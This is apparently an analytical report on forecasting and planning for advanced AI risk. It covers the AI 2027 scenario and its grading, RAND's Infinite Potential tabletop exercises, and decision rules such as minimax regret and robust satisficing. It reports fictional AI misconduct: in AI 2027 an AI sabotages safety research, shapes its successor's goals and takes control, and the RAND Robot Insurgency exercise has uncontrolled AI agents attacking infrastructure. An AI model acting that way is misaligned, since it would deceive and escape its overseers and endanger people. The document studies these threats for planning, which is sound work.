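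In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained how the group's forecasts shaped the story. The group used its early estimates of computing power directly. To decide what goals the AI systems would have, it listed several hypotheses and chose the one it thought most likely, though he recalled giving it a probability of only 10% or 20%. The forecasts of dates came later and had little effect on the story, because moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Narratives in general are harder to update than grids, where a planner can quickly change a date without revising everything that follows.

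In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. The Chinese government starts to merge its companies' research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027. Later that year, OpenBrain's staff see signs that their newest system is sabotaging safety research, and a departing employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

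The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AI gives its successor goals that suit the AI. People hand over more and more control, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

A grid might include "small American lead" as one value of a parameter, but the story also shows why the lead is small. The committee has little room to slow down in late 2027 because OpenBrain could not keep out a foreign state several months earlier. A government that accepted this sequence could pay for better security in 2026 to gain time for a decision it would face in 2027.

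The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland said they added the other ending mainly to show what success would require and to avoid seeming more confident of disaster than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find one with believable geopolitics. That suggests a few months' lead is a fragile basis for a plan, though it is only evidence of what these authors found believable.

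### What the authors claimed

*AI 2027* describes its goal as predictive accuracy, not recommendation. Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superintelligence in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode can fall well before the median. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 60% likely that the event will come later.

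According to Lifland, the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Choosing the most likely event for each month would have made the story much too calm. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of any given month leaves it out, but the chance that it happens at some point in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. Lifland thought that their story probably still had too few surprises.

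This is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but it makes the result hard to judge. Critics cannot easily tell which events the authors predict and which they included to supply a realistic amount of upheaval. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely, although every added detail makes it less likely. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the scenario differs from fiction because the authors were trying to guess what would happen. Inference Magazine's review, titled *AI 2027*, recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its authors' "millenarian" views.

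### Objections to the model and the single storyline

The dates came partly from a model of "time horizons", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The time horizon had been doubling every few months, and the dates depend heavily on whether the doublings speed up. If the next doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 months. If each takes only 5% less time, they need 100 months, so a small disagreement about this rate can move the date by years. If the doublings do not speed up at all, the time horizon never becomes infinite.

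Lifland accepts that the results are very sensitive to this number. He also credits two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, with finding real problems that led the group to change its model, though he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of work. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the timelines forecast, had expected AI to take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as the project's other forecasters did.

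The group has since added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three methods give similar dates for the automation of coding, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

A different objection is that *AI 2027* has only one storyline until the committee votes, so both endings share the fast progress, the theft and the dangerous AI system. Planners therefore cannot use it to test how a strategy would fare if progress stalled. They can do so with the five storylines from the Centre for Future Generations, because progress stalls in one of them.

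The authors responded by inviting other people to write alternatives, with prizes for the best. More than a year later, Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones had appeared. Some critics registered predictions instead. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, for example, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing especially frightening will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. Such a list is easy to score, but it does not identify what a planner should prepare for.

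### How well it forecast

The group first graded the scenario in February 2026, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). These are some of the results:

| Subject | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
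| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors converted the numerical predictions into a pace, where 100% means events are keeping up with the story. They put the overall pace at about 65%. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 ÷ 0.65, or about 49 months, and arrive in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay superintelligence to mid-2030.

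Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It judged the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged its companies' AI projects.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on choices that other graders might make differently. The first grading averaged the results by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but nearly half of those concerned computing power. Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of the authors' corrected curve but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they first published, which contained an error. The later grading also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the missed coding score, so part of the improvement may come from the change of method.

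Describing the pace with a single figure also assumes that the same events happen in the same order, only faster or slower. If AI progress runs at 75% of the predicted pace but China responds two years late, or never, the theft might come after the committee's decision, or there might be no race for the committee to worry about.

*AI 2027* has so far been a fairly good short-range forecast, though it predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about the coding test, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. But the predictions graded so far are the easier ones, since the story up to 2026 is based largely on existing trends. *AI 2027* warns that the rest is much less certain. The claims that matter most for existential risk, those about alignment, remain untested because, as a commenter on *Grading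 AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out, nobody can yet grade them the way they can grade a test score.

### Whether it helped people plan

A scenario can help people prepare even if its dates are wrong, as Shell's did in 1973, and accurate dates don't guarantee that it will change anything. Lifland wanted *AI 2027* to give other people a concrete starting point for argument and to help those who agreed with it set priorities. It received much more attention than he had expected, and he thinks that people who entered AI safety because of it have a clearer threat model than they otherwise would. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. Showing that would require finding a decision that changed because of the scenario and explaining why the new one was better.

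In their RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios without relying on the forecast dates. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI in the same way, with agreed triggers for reassessing the plan. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

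Applied to *AI 2027*, this advice would separate the lessons that depend on the date from those that do not. A funder who believed the scenario's date for superintelligence might cancel every programme that needed ten years to produce results, and would regret it if superintelligence arrived in 2040. Paying for better security at AI companies, in response to the theft in the scenario, would be useful whichever date was right.

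### Intelligence Rising

Exercises let planners work through a situation several times with different people. *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which participants explore possible futures for AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), written by people involved in the game, draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It reports that races to develop AI were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. It also emphasises how quickly AI could transform the world.

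Forty-three games is a large number for this kind of work, and a pattern that recurs with different players is unlikely to be one group's quirk. But the game's design could still produce it. Designers who give rival teams a powerful technology to compete for should expect races, whether or not real governments would behave that way. They could test for this effect by changing the rules, for example by making agreements easier to verify, and seeing whether races became less common.

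### RAND's Infinite Potential exercises

RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence, called Infinite Potential, are much shorter. Between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In a typical session they play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss what to recommend, then learn how the situation has changed and discuss it again.

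*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that began in spring 2025. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group had a single official among its 12 members, while another consisted entirely of officials.

In the first turn, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

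What participants wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

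In a grid, a planner could pick the best response to each possible attacker. The officials in the exercise had to respond without knowing who the attacker was, and the responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed participants towards more aggressive action.

Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" actions, which they would take whoever was responsible. They proposed strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They also wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies, and to have backup systems for essential services.

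The label "no-regret" is slightly too strong. These actions make sense whichever suspect on the list is responsible, but only if an attack has happened or is likely. Plans are cheap, but isolating a large data centre that turned out to be uncompromised would be an expensive mistake. A government deciding today also has to weigh the cost of stronger defences against other uses of the money, which participants in a simulated emergency had little reason to do.

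*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions that used a second scenario, this one about competition. China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months, and an American company then claims to have built it already and asks the government for support. Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

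The participants disagreed about what to do about China. Those who thought that the first country to build advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured faster and more aggressive action, even if it bypassed normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. They could not settle this during the exercise because it depended on facts about AI that they did not have. A planner can at least learn from the disagreement which facts to investigate.

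RAND has continued the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better biological surveillance and early warning, closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and more intelligence work. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

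### What an exercise can establish

One session is enough to show that something is possible. If experienced officials favour confronting China over an attack that an AI system carried out, then sensible officials can make that mistake. A session can also suggest a gap in preparations. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises believed that the United States had no adequate plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, which researchers can check afterwards by looking for such a plan.

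Exercises cannot show how often something would happen. Suppose RAND had picked its four groups at random from all the officials who might face such a crisis, and all four had made the same choice. Even if only 47% of all possible groups would make that choice, there would be a 5% chance of this result (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so a unanimous result would still be compatible with a minority view. RAND actually invited people with a connection to AI policy or national security, along with others whom they recommended, so its groups were not random. And people who have two hours and face no consequences may choose differently from people in a real emergency.

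The designers' assumptions also shape the findings. The first turn of Robot Insurgency is about an attack from an unknown source, so participants predictably asked for better ways to identify attackers. They also preferred incompatible responses, which is more informative because the designers had not built that result in so directly. Everyone at the table advises the same president, so a script supplies the moves of China and the AI agents. Such an exercise is good at showing what officials would want to know, but it reveals little about how an opponent would react to them.

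Smith and colleagues write that, after enough sessions, RAND intends to look for trends and judge which policies are best. More sessions would give a clearer picture of how American officials respond to each scenario, but they would not correct a mistake in the scenario, because every group would be responding to it. For example, if real AI agents would spread much more slowly than the script assumes, RAND could still favour the wrong defences after a thousand sessions.

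It is safer to treat the results of tabletop exercises as hypotheses and test them in other ways. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which covers what businesses and civil society can do to reduce risks from AI, combined five tabletop exercises with a literature review and interviews with practitioners. An idea that appears in all three deserves more confidence than one that appears only in an exercise.

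### When a published scenario changes events

Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario can affect the events it describes, because the governments and companies in it can read it and act on it. This effect is called reflexivity. People may take a warning seriously enough to prevent the danger it describes, but a warning can also help bring about that danger by convincing rivals that a race has already begun.

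*AI 2027* could have encouraged either coordination or racing. According to Wikipedia's article on the AI Futures Project, US Vice President J. D. Vance reportedly read the scenario and referred to its warnings in conversations about international coordination on AI, as its authors would have hoped. But an official could also conclude from the same story that the country with the larger lead will have more choices, and that his own country should therefore hurry.

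The main argument for publishing scenarios is that secret ones get little criticism. Johnson and titotal could find faults in the model because it was public, and anyone can compare the predictions with what happens. Publication also lets people outside government and the AI companies take part in a decision that affects them. The main argument against publishing is that authors cannot control which lesson readers draw. In this case the risk of starting a race was probably modest, since the heads of three leading AI companies had already predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. The risk would have been greater if the authors had revealed a danger or an opportunity that governments had not noticed.

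Reflexivity also makes scenarios harder to grade. If governments slow AI development and no catastrophe follows, the authors may have been wrong about the danger, or their warning may have worked. The AI Futures Project now states its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so a successful warning no longer counts as a failed forecast. But if governments do step in, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

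The group's next scenario tries to use reflexivity deliberately. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow AI development. A narrative written as a recommendation becomes a detailed theory of victory, and readers can look for the step at which it would fail. One commenter argued that *AI 2040* left out the obvious possibility that the American government would simply take over the AI companies. Readers may also struggle to tell which events the authors want and which they included only for realism, so writers should mark the difference.

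Organisers of exercises have to limit what they publish, because their reports can reveal weaknesses to an attacker. They can reasonably publish the scenario and the general gaps, such as the lack of a shutdown plan, since officials need public support to pay for fixes. They should give the details of particular vulnerable systems only to the people who can repair them.

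## Comparing strategies when probabilities are in doubt

A government still has to choose a strategy when its advisers disagree about the facts, as the participants in RAND's exercises did. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody can say which scenario will occur, but these rules often lead to different choices even with the same information.

Suppose a group of governments must decide how to handle a new technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. Their officials have narrowed the future to three scenarios: the technology develops slowly; it develops fast and engineers find safeguards that work; or it develops fast and no safeguard works. The governments could agree to halt development, let it continue while they build up defences, or mix the two by restricting the riskiest work and paying for some defences. The table gives invented chances of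 avoiding catastrophe:

| Strategy | Slow | Fast, safeguards work | Fast, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Defences first | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Even the halt leaves a large risk, because some developers would continue in secret. The officials might dispute these entries too, but we assume for now that they accept them and disagree only about which scenario is likely.

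Planners can start by discarding any strategy that is dominated, meaning that another strategy does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this step, and the hard part is choosing among the strategies that remain. None of the three strategies here is dominated, so all three remain.

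### What the main rules recommend

Let *v*(*a*, *s*) be the entry for strategy *a* in scenario *s*, and *p*(*s*) the probability of that scenario. The expected value of a strategy is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*) over all scenarios, and the expected-value rule selects the strategy with the highest sum. Officials who have no probabilities can give every scenario the same weight, which is the Laplace rule. Defences then score (0.97 + 0.92 + 0.20) ÷ 3, or 0.697, just ahead of the mix at 0.687 and the halt at 0.650.

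This result depends on how the officials divide up the future. If they split the third scenario in two, according to which country develops the technology first, and keep the entries the same, futures without safeguards get half the weight instead of a third. The halt then scores highest, at 0.625, against 0.620 for the mix and 0.573 for defences, although nobody has learned anything new. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed axioms for choice under ignorance, including the requirement that duplicating a scenario make no difference. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of such rules, counts this as a convincing reason to reject equal weights.

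The maximin rule uses no weights. The statistician Abraham Wald studied it for cases without known probabilities. Officials find the lowest entry for each strategy, min *v*(*a*, *s*), and choose the strategy whose lowest entry is highest. The lowest entries are 0.55 for the halt, 0.20 for defences and 0.42 for the mix, so officials using maximin choose the halt.

Maximin can give too much weight to a scenario that the governments can do little about, though many people find its caution attractive when extinction is possible. Suppose the officials add a fourth scenario, an asteroid impact, in which the chances of avoiding catastrophe are 0.02 with the halt, 0.03 with defences and 0.02 with the mix. Maximin now selects defences because of that single percentage point, however the strategies compare in the other scenarios. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic". If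 the officials applied it to final outcomes instead of chances, it would rank the strategies equally, since each can end in catastrophe.

Hurwicz proposed a compromise. Officials choose a number α between 0 and 1 to express their pessimism, and score each strategy as α × its lowest entry + (1 − α) × its highest. Defences score highest if α is below 0.29, the mix does between 0.29 and 0.38, and the halt does above that. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* finds that the axioms favour this rule. But the score depends only on the lowest and highest entries, so the entry for defences in the second scenario could drop from 0.92 to 0.21 without changing their score.

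### Minimax regret

Officials can also compare each strategy with the best they could have done in the same scenario. The regret of strategy *a* in scenario *s* is the highest entry in that scenario's column minus *v*(*a*, *s*). Under minimax regret, they choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest:

| Strategy | Slow | Fast, safeguards work | Fast, no safeguards | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
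| Halt | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Defences first | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mixed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.13 | **0.16** |

The mix ranks first overall, though it is not the best strategy in any single scenario. The asteroid scenario would not affect this result, because no strategy's regret there exceeds 0.01.

Planners of flood defences, waste management and energy supply use minimax regret, sometimes under the name "least worst regret". In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain that public bodies like a clear procedure that doesn't require them to defend any probabilities. They also compared minimax regret with the cost version of maximin on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where costs ranged from 0 to 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with maximin. Using the known probabilities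 to minimise expected cost would have given an average of 0.325, only slightly lower than minimax regret achieved without them.

But the choice may rest on very few scenarios. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners set *n* quantities, such as the amounts to spend on *n* programmes, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer. Suppose the governments could split their effort between the halt and defences in any ratio, and the results changed in proportion to the split. Under minimax regret, they would put about 48% of their effort into defences, which makes the regrets in the second and third scenarios equal. The officials could delete the slow scenario and get the same answer. They avoid arguing about probabilities, but a dispute about which extreme scenarios to include could matter just as much.

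### Satisficing

Under a satisficing rule, officials judge whether each strategy is good enough. They choose a threshold *t* and count the scenarios in which *v*(*a*, *s*) is at least *t*. If *t* is 0.5, the halt wins because it passes in all three scenarios, while the others pass in two each. If *t* is 0.7, defences and the mix tie with two passes each. If *t* is 0.9, only defences pass in any scenario. The mix does not win outright at any threshold. Officials who cannot agree on probabilities may find it just as hard to agree on the threshold, and anyone who knows the table can work out which threshold favours which strategy.

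### Break-even analysis

Applying four defensible rules to the same table has led to different choices, and each of the three strategies came out best under at least one rule. Before arguing about the rules, the officials can find out how much they need to know about the probabilities, as the foundation's trustees did for early and late arrival.

Let *q* be the probability of the third scenario, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected values are:

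- Halt: 0.70 − 0.15*q*
- Defences first: 0.945 − 0.745*q*
- Mixed: 0.82 − 0.40*q*

Defences and the mix are equally good when 0.125 = 0.345*q*, or *q* ≈ 0.36. The mix and the halt are equally good when 0.12 = 0.25*q*, or *q* = 0.48. So defences are best if the third scenario is less than about 36% likely, the mix is best between about 36% and 48%, and the halt is best above 48%. If the officials' estimates fall on both sides of a boundary, they need evidence on whether safeguards will work, and a better forecast of something else may not help.

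The boundaries shift if the first two scenarios are not equally likely. The lower one could be anywhere from 29% to 42%, and the upper one from 38% to 55%, depending on how the officials divide the remaining probability between those scenarios. Defences are therefore best below 29%, and the halt is best above about 55%, however they divide it.

The main advantage of the mix is that it limits the loss from misjudging *q*. If *q* turned out to be 0 or 1, the mix would fall short of the best strategy by at most about 13 percentage points, whereas defences could fall short by 35. Even at the value of *q* most favourable to it, about 41%, the mix beats the next best strategy by less than two points.

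David Robalino and Robert Lempert drew a similar map for climate policy in 2000. They compared a carbon tax with a tax combined with subsidies for new technology, and varied the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Such a map doesn't show which probabilities are correct, so officials whose estimates fall on different sides of a boundary still need some way to choose.

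### Adding a strategy that nobody wants

Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth strategy, a drastic plan designed only for the third scenario. It has a 0.10 chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of the first two scenarios and a 0.80 chance in the third. If the first two scenarios are equally likely, this plan has the highest expected value only when *q* is above about 71%. If every official puts *q* below that, none of them would choose it.

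Even so, adding the plan changes which strategy minimax regret selects. The best entry in the third column rises from 0.55 to 0.80, so every other strategy's regret there rises by 0.25. The largest regrets are now 0.32 for the halt, 0.60 for defences, 0.38 for the mix and 0.87 for the new plan, so minimax regret selects the halt. The officials preferred the mix to the halt before anyone mentioned the plan, and the chances of survival under those two strategies have not changed.

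The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and called it very serious, because he thought an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Minimax regret violates this principle, which decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary warn that interested parties can exploit minimax regret, and here a supporter of the halt could win by proposing a plan that he doesn't want. The officials also cannot rank the strategies once and cross off any that prove impossible. As *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains, no single ranking can represent the choices of someone who minimises regret, so the officials would have to recalculate whenever the list of strategies changed.

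Defenders of minimax regret have several replies. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, argues that breaking the principle matters only if it makes someone worse off. If minimax regret selects a single strategy, no other strategy dominates it, so the officials never knowingly reject one that is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. He also cites Amartya Sen's view that nobody can judge such a principle without considering the context of the decision. The new plan arguably supplies some context, because the officials now know that survival in the third scenario is much more achievable than they thought.

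Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax regret include a weaker form of independence, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also uses. Under this axiom, adding a new strategy cannot change the choice among the existing ones if, in every scenario, at least one of them does as well as the new one. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this prevents decoy effects, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar one look attractive. But the drastic plan is the best strategy in the third scenario, so the axiom allows its addition to change the choice among the others.

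These replies show that minimax regret is coherent, but they don't remove the objection in this case. If the officials choose the mix and the third scenario occurs, humanity has a 0.42 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whether or not someone once proposed a plan with a 0.80 chance. Regret is a reasonable measure for an official whom others will judge against the alternatives, but less so for people who mainly want to survive. Regret can still help the officials find weaknesses. Since the mix has a regret of 0.38 in the third scenario, they should ask whether they could add to it whatever makes the drastic plan work there.

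Officials who can agree on a range for *q* have a partial remedy. Suppose they agree that it lies between 30% and 60%, and measure regret in expected value at each point in that range. The mix then has the smallest maximum regret, 0.03. The drastic plan is never the best strategy within the range, so including it doesn't change the regret of the other strategies, though this remedy works only while officials agree on the range.

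### Robust satisficing

Lempert and other researchers in the field often recommend choosing robust strategies over optimal ones. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) call this norm robust satisficing and ask what could justify it. They focus on its use in Robust Decision Making, RAND's method of testing strategies in many simulated futures.

It seems unwise to rely on one probability estimate when others fit the evidence equally well, and the case for robustness starts from this concern. The philosopher John Broome instead recommends that policymakers who lack good probabilities estimate them as well as they can and maximise expected value. An official who follows this advice and puts *q* at 30% will choose defences. If the evidence is also compatible with 60%, that choice could reduce the chance of survival to 0.50, when a halt would have given 0.61.

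Philosophers have suggested rules that use the whole range of probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad think these can also give a few of the probabilities too much influence. They compare each admissible probability to a member of a committee. Suppose the committee has a member for every value of *q* from 30% to 60%. One rule permits any strategy that at least one member considers best, so it permits all three. A stricter rule permits only a strategy that every member considers best, so it permits none. A third selects the strategy with the highest minimum expected value, which here means following the member at 60% and choosing the halt, regardless of what the other members think.

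Under robust satisficing, each member instead approves every strategy whose expected value is good enough, and the strategy with the most approvals wins. An older rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, counts only the members who consider a strategy the best. The table compares the two, giving equal weight to each value of *q* in the range:

| Strategy | Best | At least 0.60 | At least 0.65 | At least 0.70 |
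|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40% | 100% | 11% | 0% |
| Defences first | 21% | 54% | 32% | 10% |
| Mixed | 39% | 83% | 42% | 0% |

The halt narrowly wins under Starr's rule, while under robust satisficing, a different strategy wins at each of the three thresholds. The mix can now win outright, which it could not do when the officials counted scenarios. Counting scenarios is still more common in Robust Decision Making, so anyone who recommends robust satisficing should specify which version they mean.

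### Why "good enough" instead of "best"

Starr's rule rewards robustness without setting a threshold for "good enough", so robustness does not itself require one. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore draw a separate justification for the threshold from the theory of voting. Starr's rule works like an ordinary election, in which each voter supports one candidate, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate.

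Starr's rule suffers from vote-splitting, as ordinary elections do. Suppose the officials divide the halt into two almost identical treaties, one slightly better at lower values of *q* and the other at higher values. Each might be the best strategy on about 20% of the range, so the mix wins with 39%, although support for a halt has not changed. Approval voting avoids this, because a member who approves of one treaty will normally approve of the other. Vote-splitting matters a great deal in policy analysis, because an analyst can divide any strategy into as many variants as she likes.

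The argument only works if the standard for approval does not depend on the other options. Lempert and his colleagues usually define an acceptable result as one with small regret, partly so that decision-makers will not look foolish in retrospect. This definition brings back the problem with the fourth strategy. If the officials count scenarios in which regret is no more than 0.20, the mix passes in all three. Adding the drastic plan reduces this to two, and the mix then only ties with defences. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold.

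They add that a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better than regret does. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, and scientists discovered that nobody could have prevented it, regret would be zero even though the outcome was a catastrophe.

Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the comparison with voting has a limit, because approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best method. For example, the officials could compare the strategies two at a time, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Across the range from 30% to 60%, the mix is better than the halt for 60% of the values and better than defences for 79%, so it wins both comparisons.

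### Hidden probabilities

Analysts recommend robust satisficing because they distrust probabilities, but choosing which scenarios to count has the same effect as assigning probabilities, as the debate over climate scenarios showed. Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues, who proposed an early measure of robustness in 1972, noted that counting acceptable outcomes equally is the same as maximising expected value with equal weights, if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome 0. Counting scenarios therefore has the same weakness as the Laplace rule.

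The version that uses a range of probabilities faces a related problem. The officials gave equal weight to every value of *q* from 30% to 60%. If these weights say how likely each value is to be the correct probability, then the officials' overall probability for the third scenario is the average, 45%. They have committed themselves to a single number, and could simply have used it to maximise expected value. (At 45%, the mix wins.)

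Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply based on the view, held by some philosophers, that the right response to incomplete evidence is an imprecise opinion, in which no single value in the range is correct. On this view, analysts can weight the values to give each committee member a fair hearing without judging which member is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people will find this persuasive, and note that researchers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct value exists. The reply doesn't help analysts who count scenarios, since exactly one future will occur.

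This is not necessarily a serious problem in practice. An analyst who publishes the weights and shows how far they would have to change before another strategy did better is openly doing a break-even analysis. The problem is more serious when an analyst reports that a strategy succeeded in 80% of the futures tested and readers take this to mean it has an 80% chance of success.

### Settling for less when everything is at stake

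Accepting a "good enough" chance of avoiding extinction may seem irresponsible. Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in the 1950s, argued that people who must search for options one at a time can save effort by stopping at the first acceptable one. This argument doesn't justify ignoring a better option that is already known. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that it can be rational to take a satisfactory option even when a known better one requires no extra sacrifice, but few people would accept this where human survival is at stake.

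Mogensen and Thorstad partly answer the objection by treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition. The officials would first find the strategies that pass most often, then choose among them on other grounds, such as discarding any that are dominated. But they could still miss large gains. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and better engineering raises the chances under defences to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.49. The halt, with 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, still passes in all three scenarios, while defences pass in only two. Defences would be far safer in those two scenarios and only slightly worse in the third, but they do not dominate the halt, so the second step would not discard it.

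The objection fails if the threshold applies to the final outcome. Suppose the officials divide the future finely enough that each detailed future either ends in existential catastrophe or does not. If "good enough" means that humanity keeps its prospects, then maximising the number of acceptable futures, suitably weighted, maximises the chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the officials are not settling for less. The problem arises when they set the threshold on that chance instead. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 makes a strategy acceptable, but a further rise to 0.99 does not improve its rating.

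### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is another form of robust satisficing. Officials start with a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, then work out how wrong the estimate could be before each strategy falls below the minimum. They choose the strategy that tolerates the largest error. If they estimate *q* at 30% and require an expected value of at least 0.65, they would choose the mix, which tolerates an error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 10 for defences and about 3 for the halt.

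Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, argues that info-gap theory is not new, because its model of robustness is a simple case of Wald's maximin. His other criticism, which matters more for existential risk, is that the theory measures only the safe region around a single estimate. A page of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) compares this to finding the largest circle that fits inside a region of acceptable results. Under severe uncertainty the estimate could be badly wrong, and the true value could lie far outside the circle. If *q* were 80%, the mix would give 0.50 and the halt 0.58, but the officials who chose the mix never looked that far from 30%. The method seems reasonable for an engineer with a rough measurement of a load, but it is harder to defend for a probability that informed people place anywhere between 5% and 90%.

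### Futures that nobody has listed

All of these rules take the list of scenarios as given. Philosophers and economists call it "unawareness" when a decision-maker fails to conceive of a relevant event, action or outcome. Someone who is uncertain about the third scenario can still assign it a range of probabilities, but nobody can do that for a scenario that nobody has thought of.

As with threat models, a strategy that does well in every listed scenario can still fail in one that isn't listed. The list may also make the strategy look safer than it is, because people usually design strategies with the listed scenarios in mind. For example, the officials' three scenarios all concern the speed of the technology and its safeguards. The officials could improve the halt's results in all three by giving inspectors sweeping powers, without considering what would happen if a dictator took control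 of the inspectorate.

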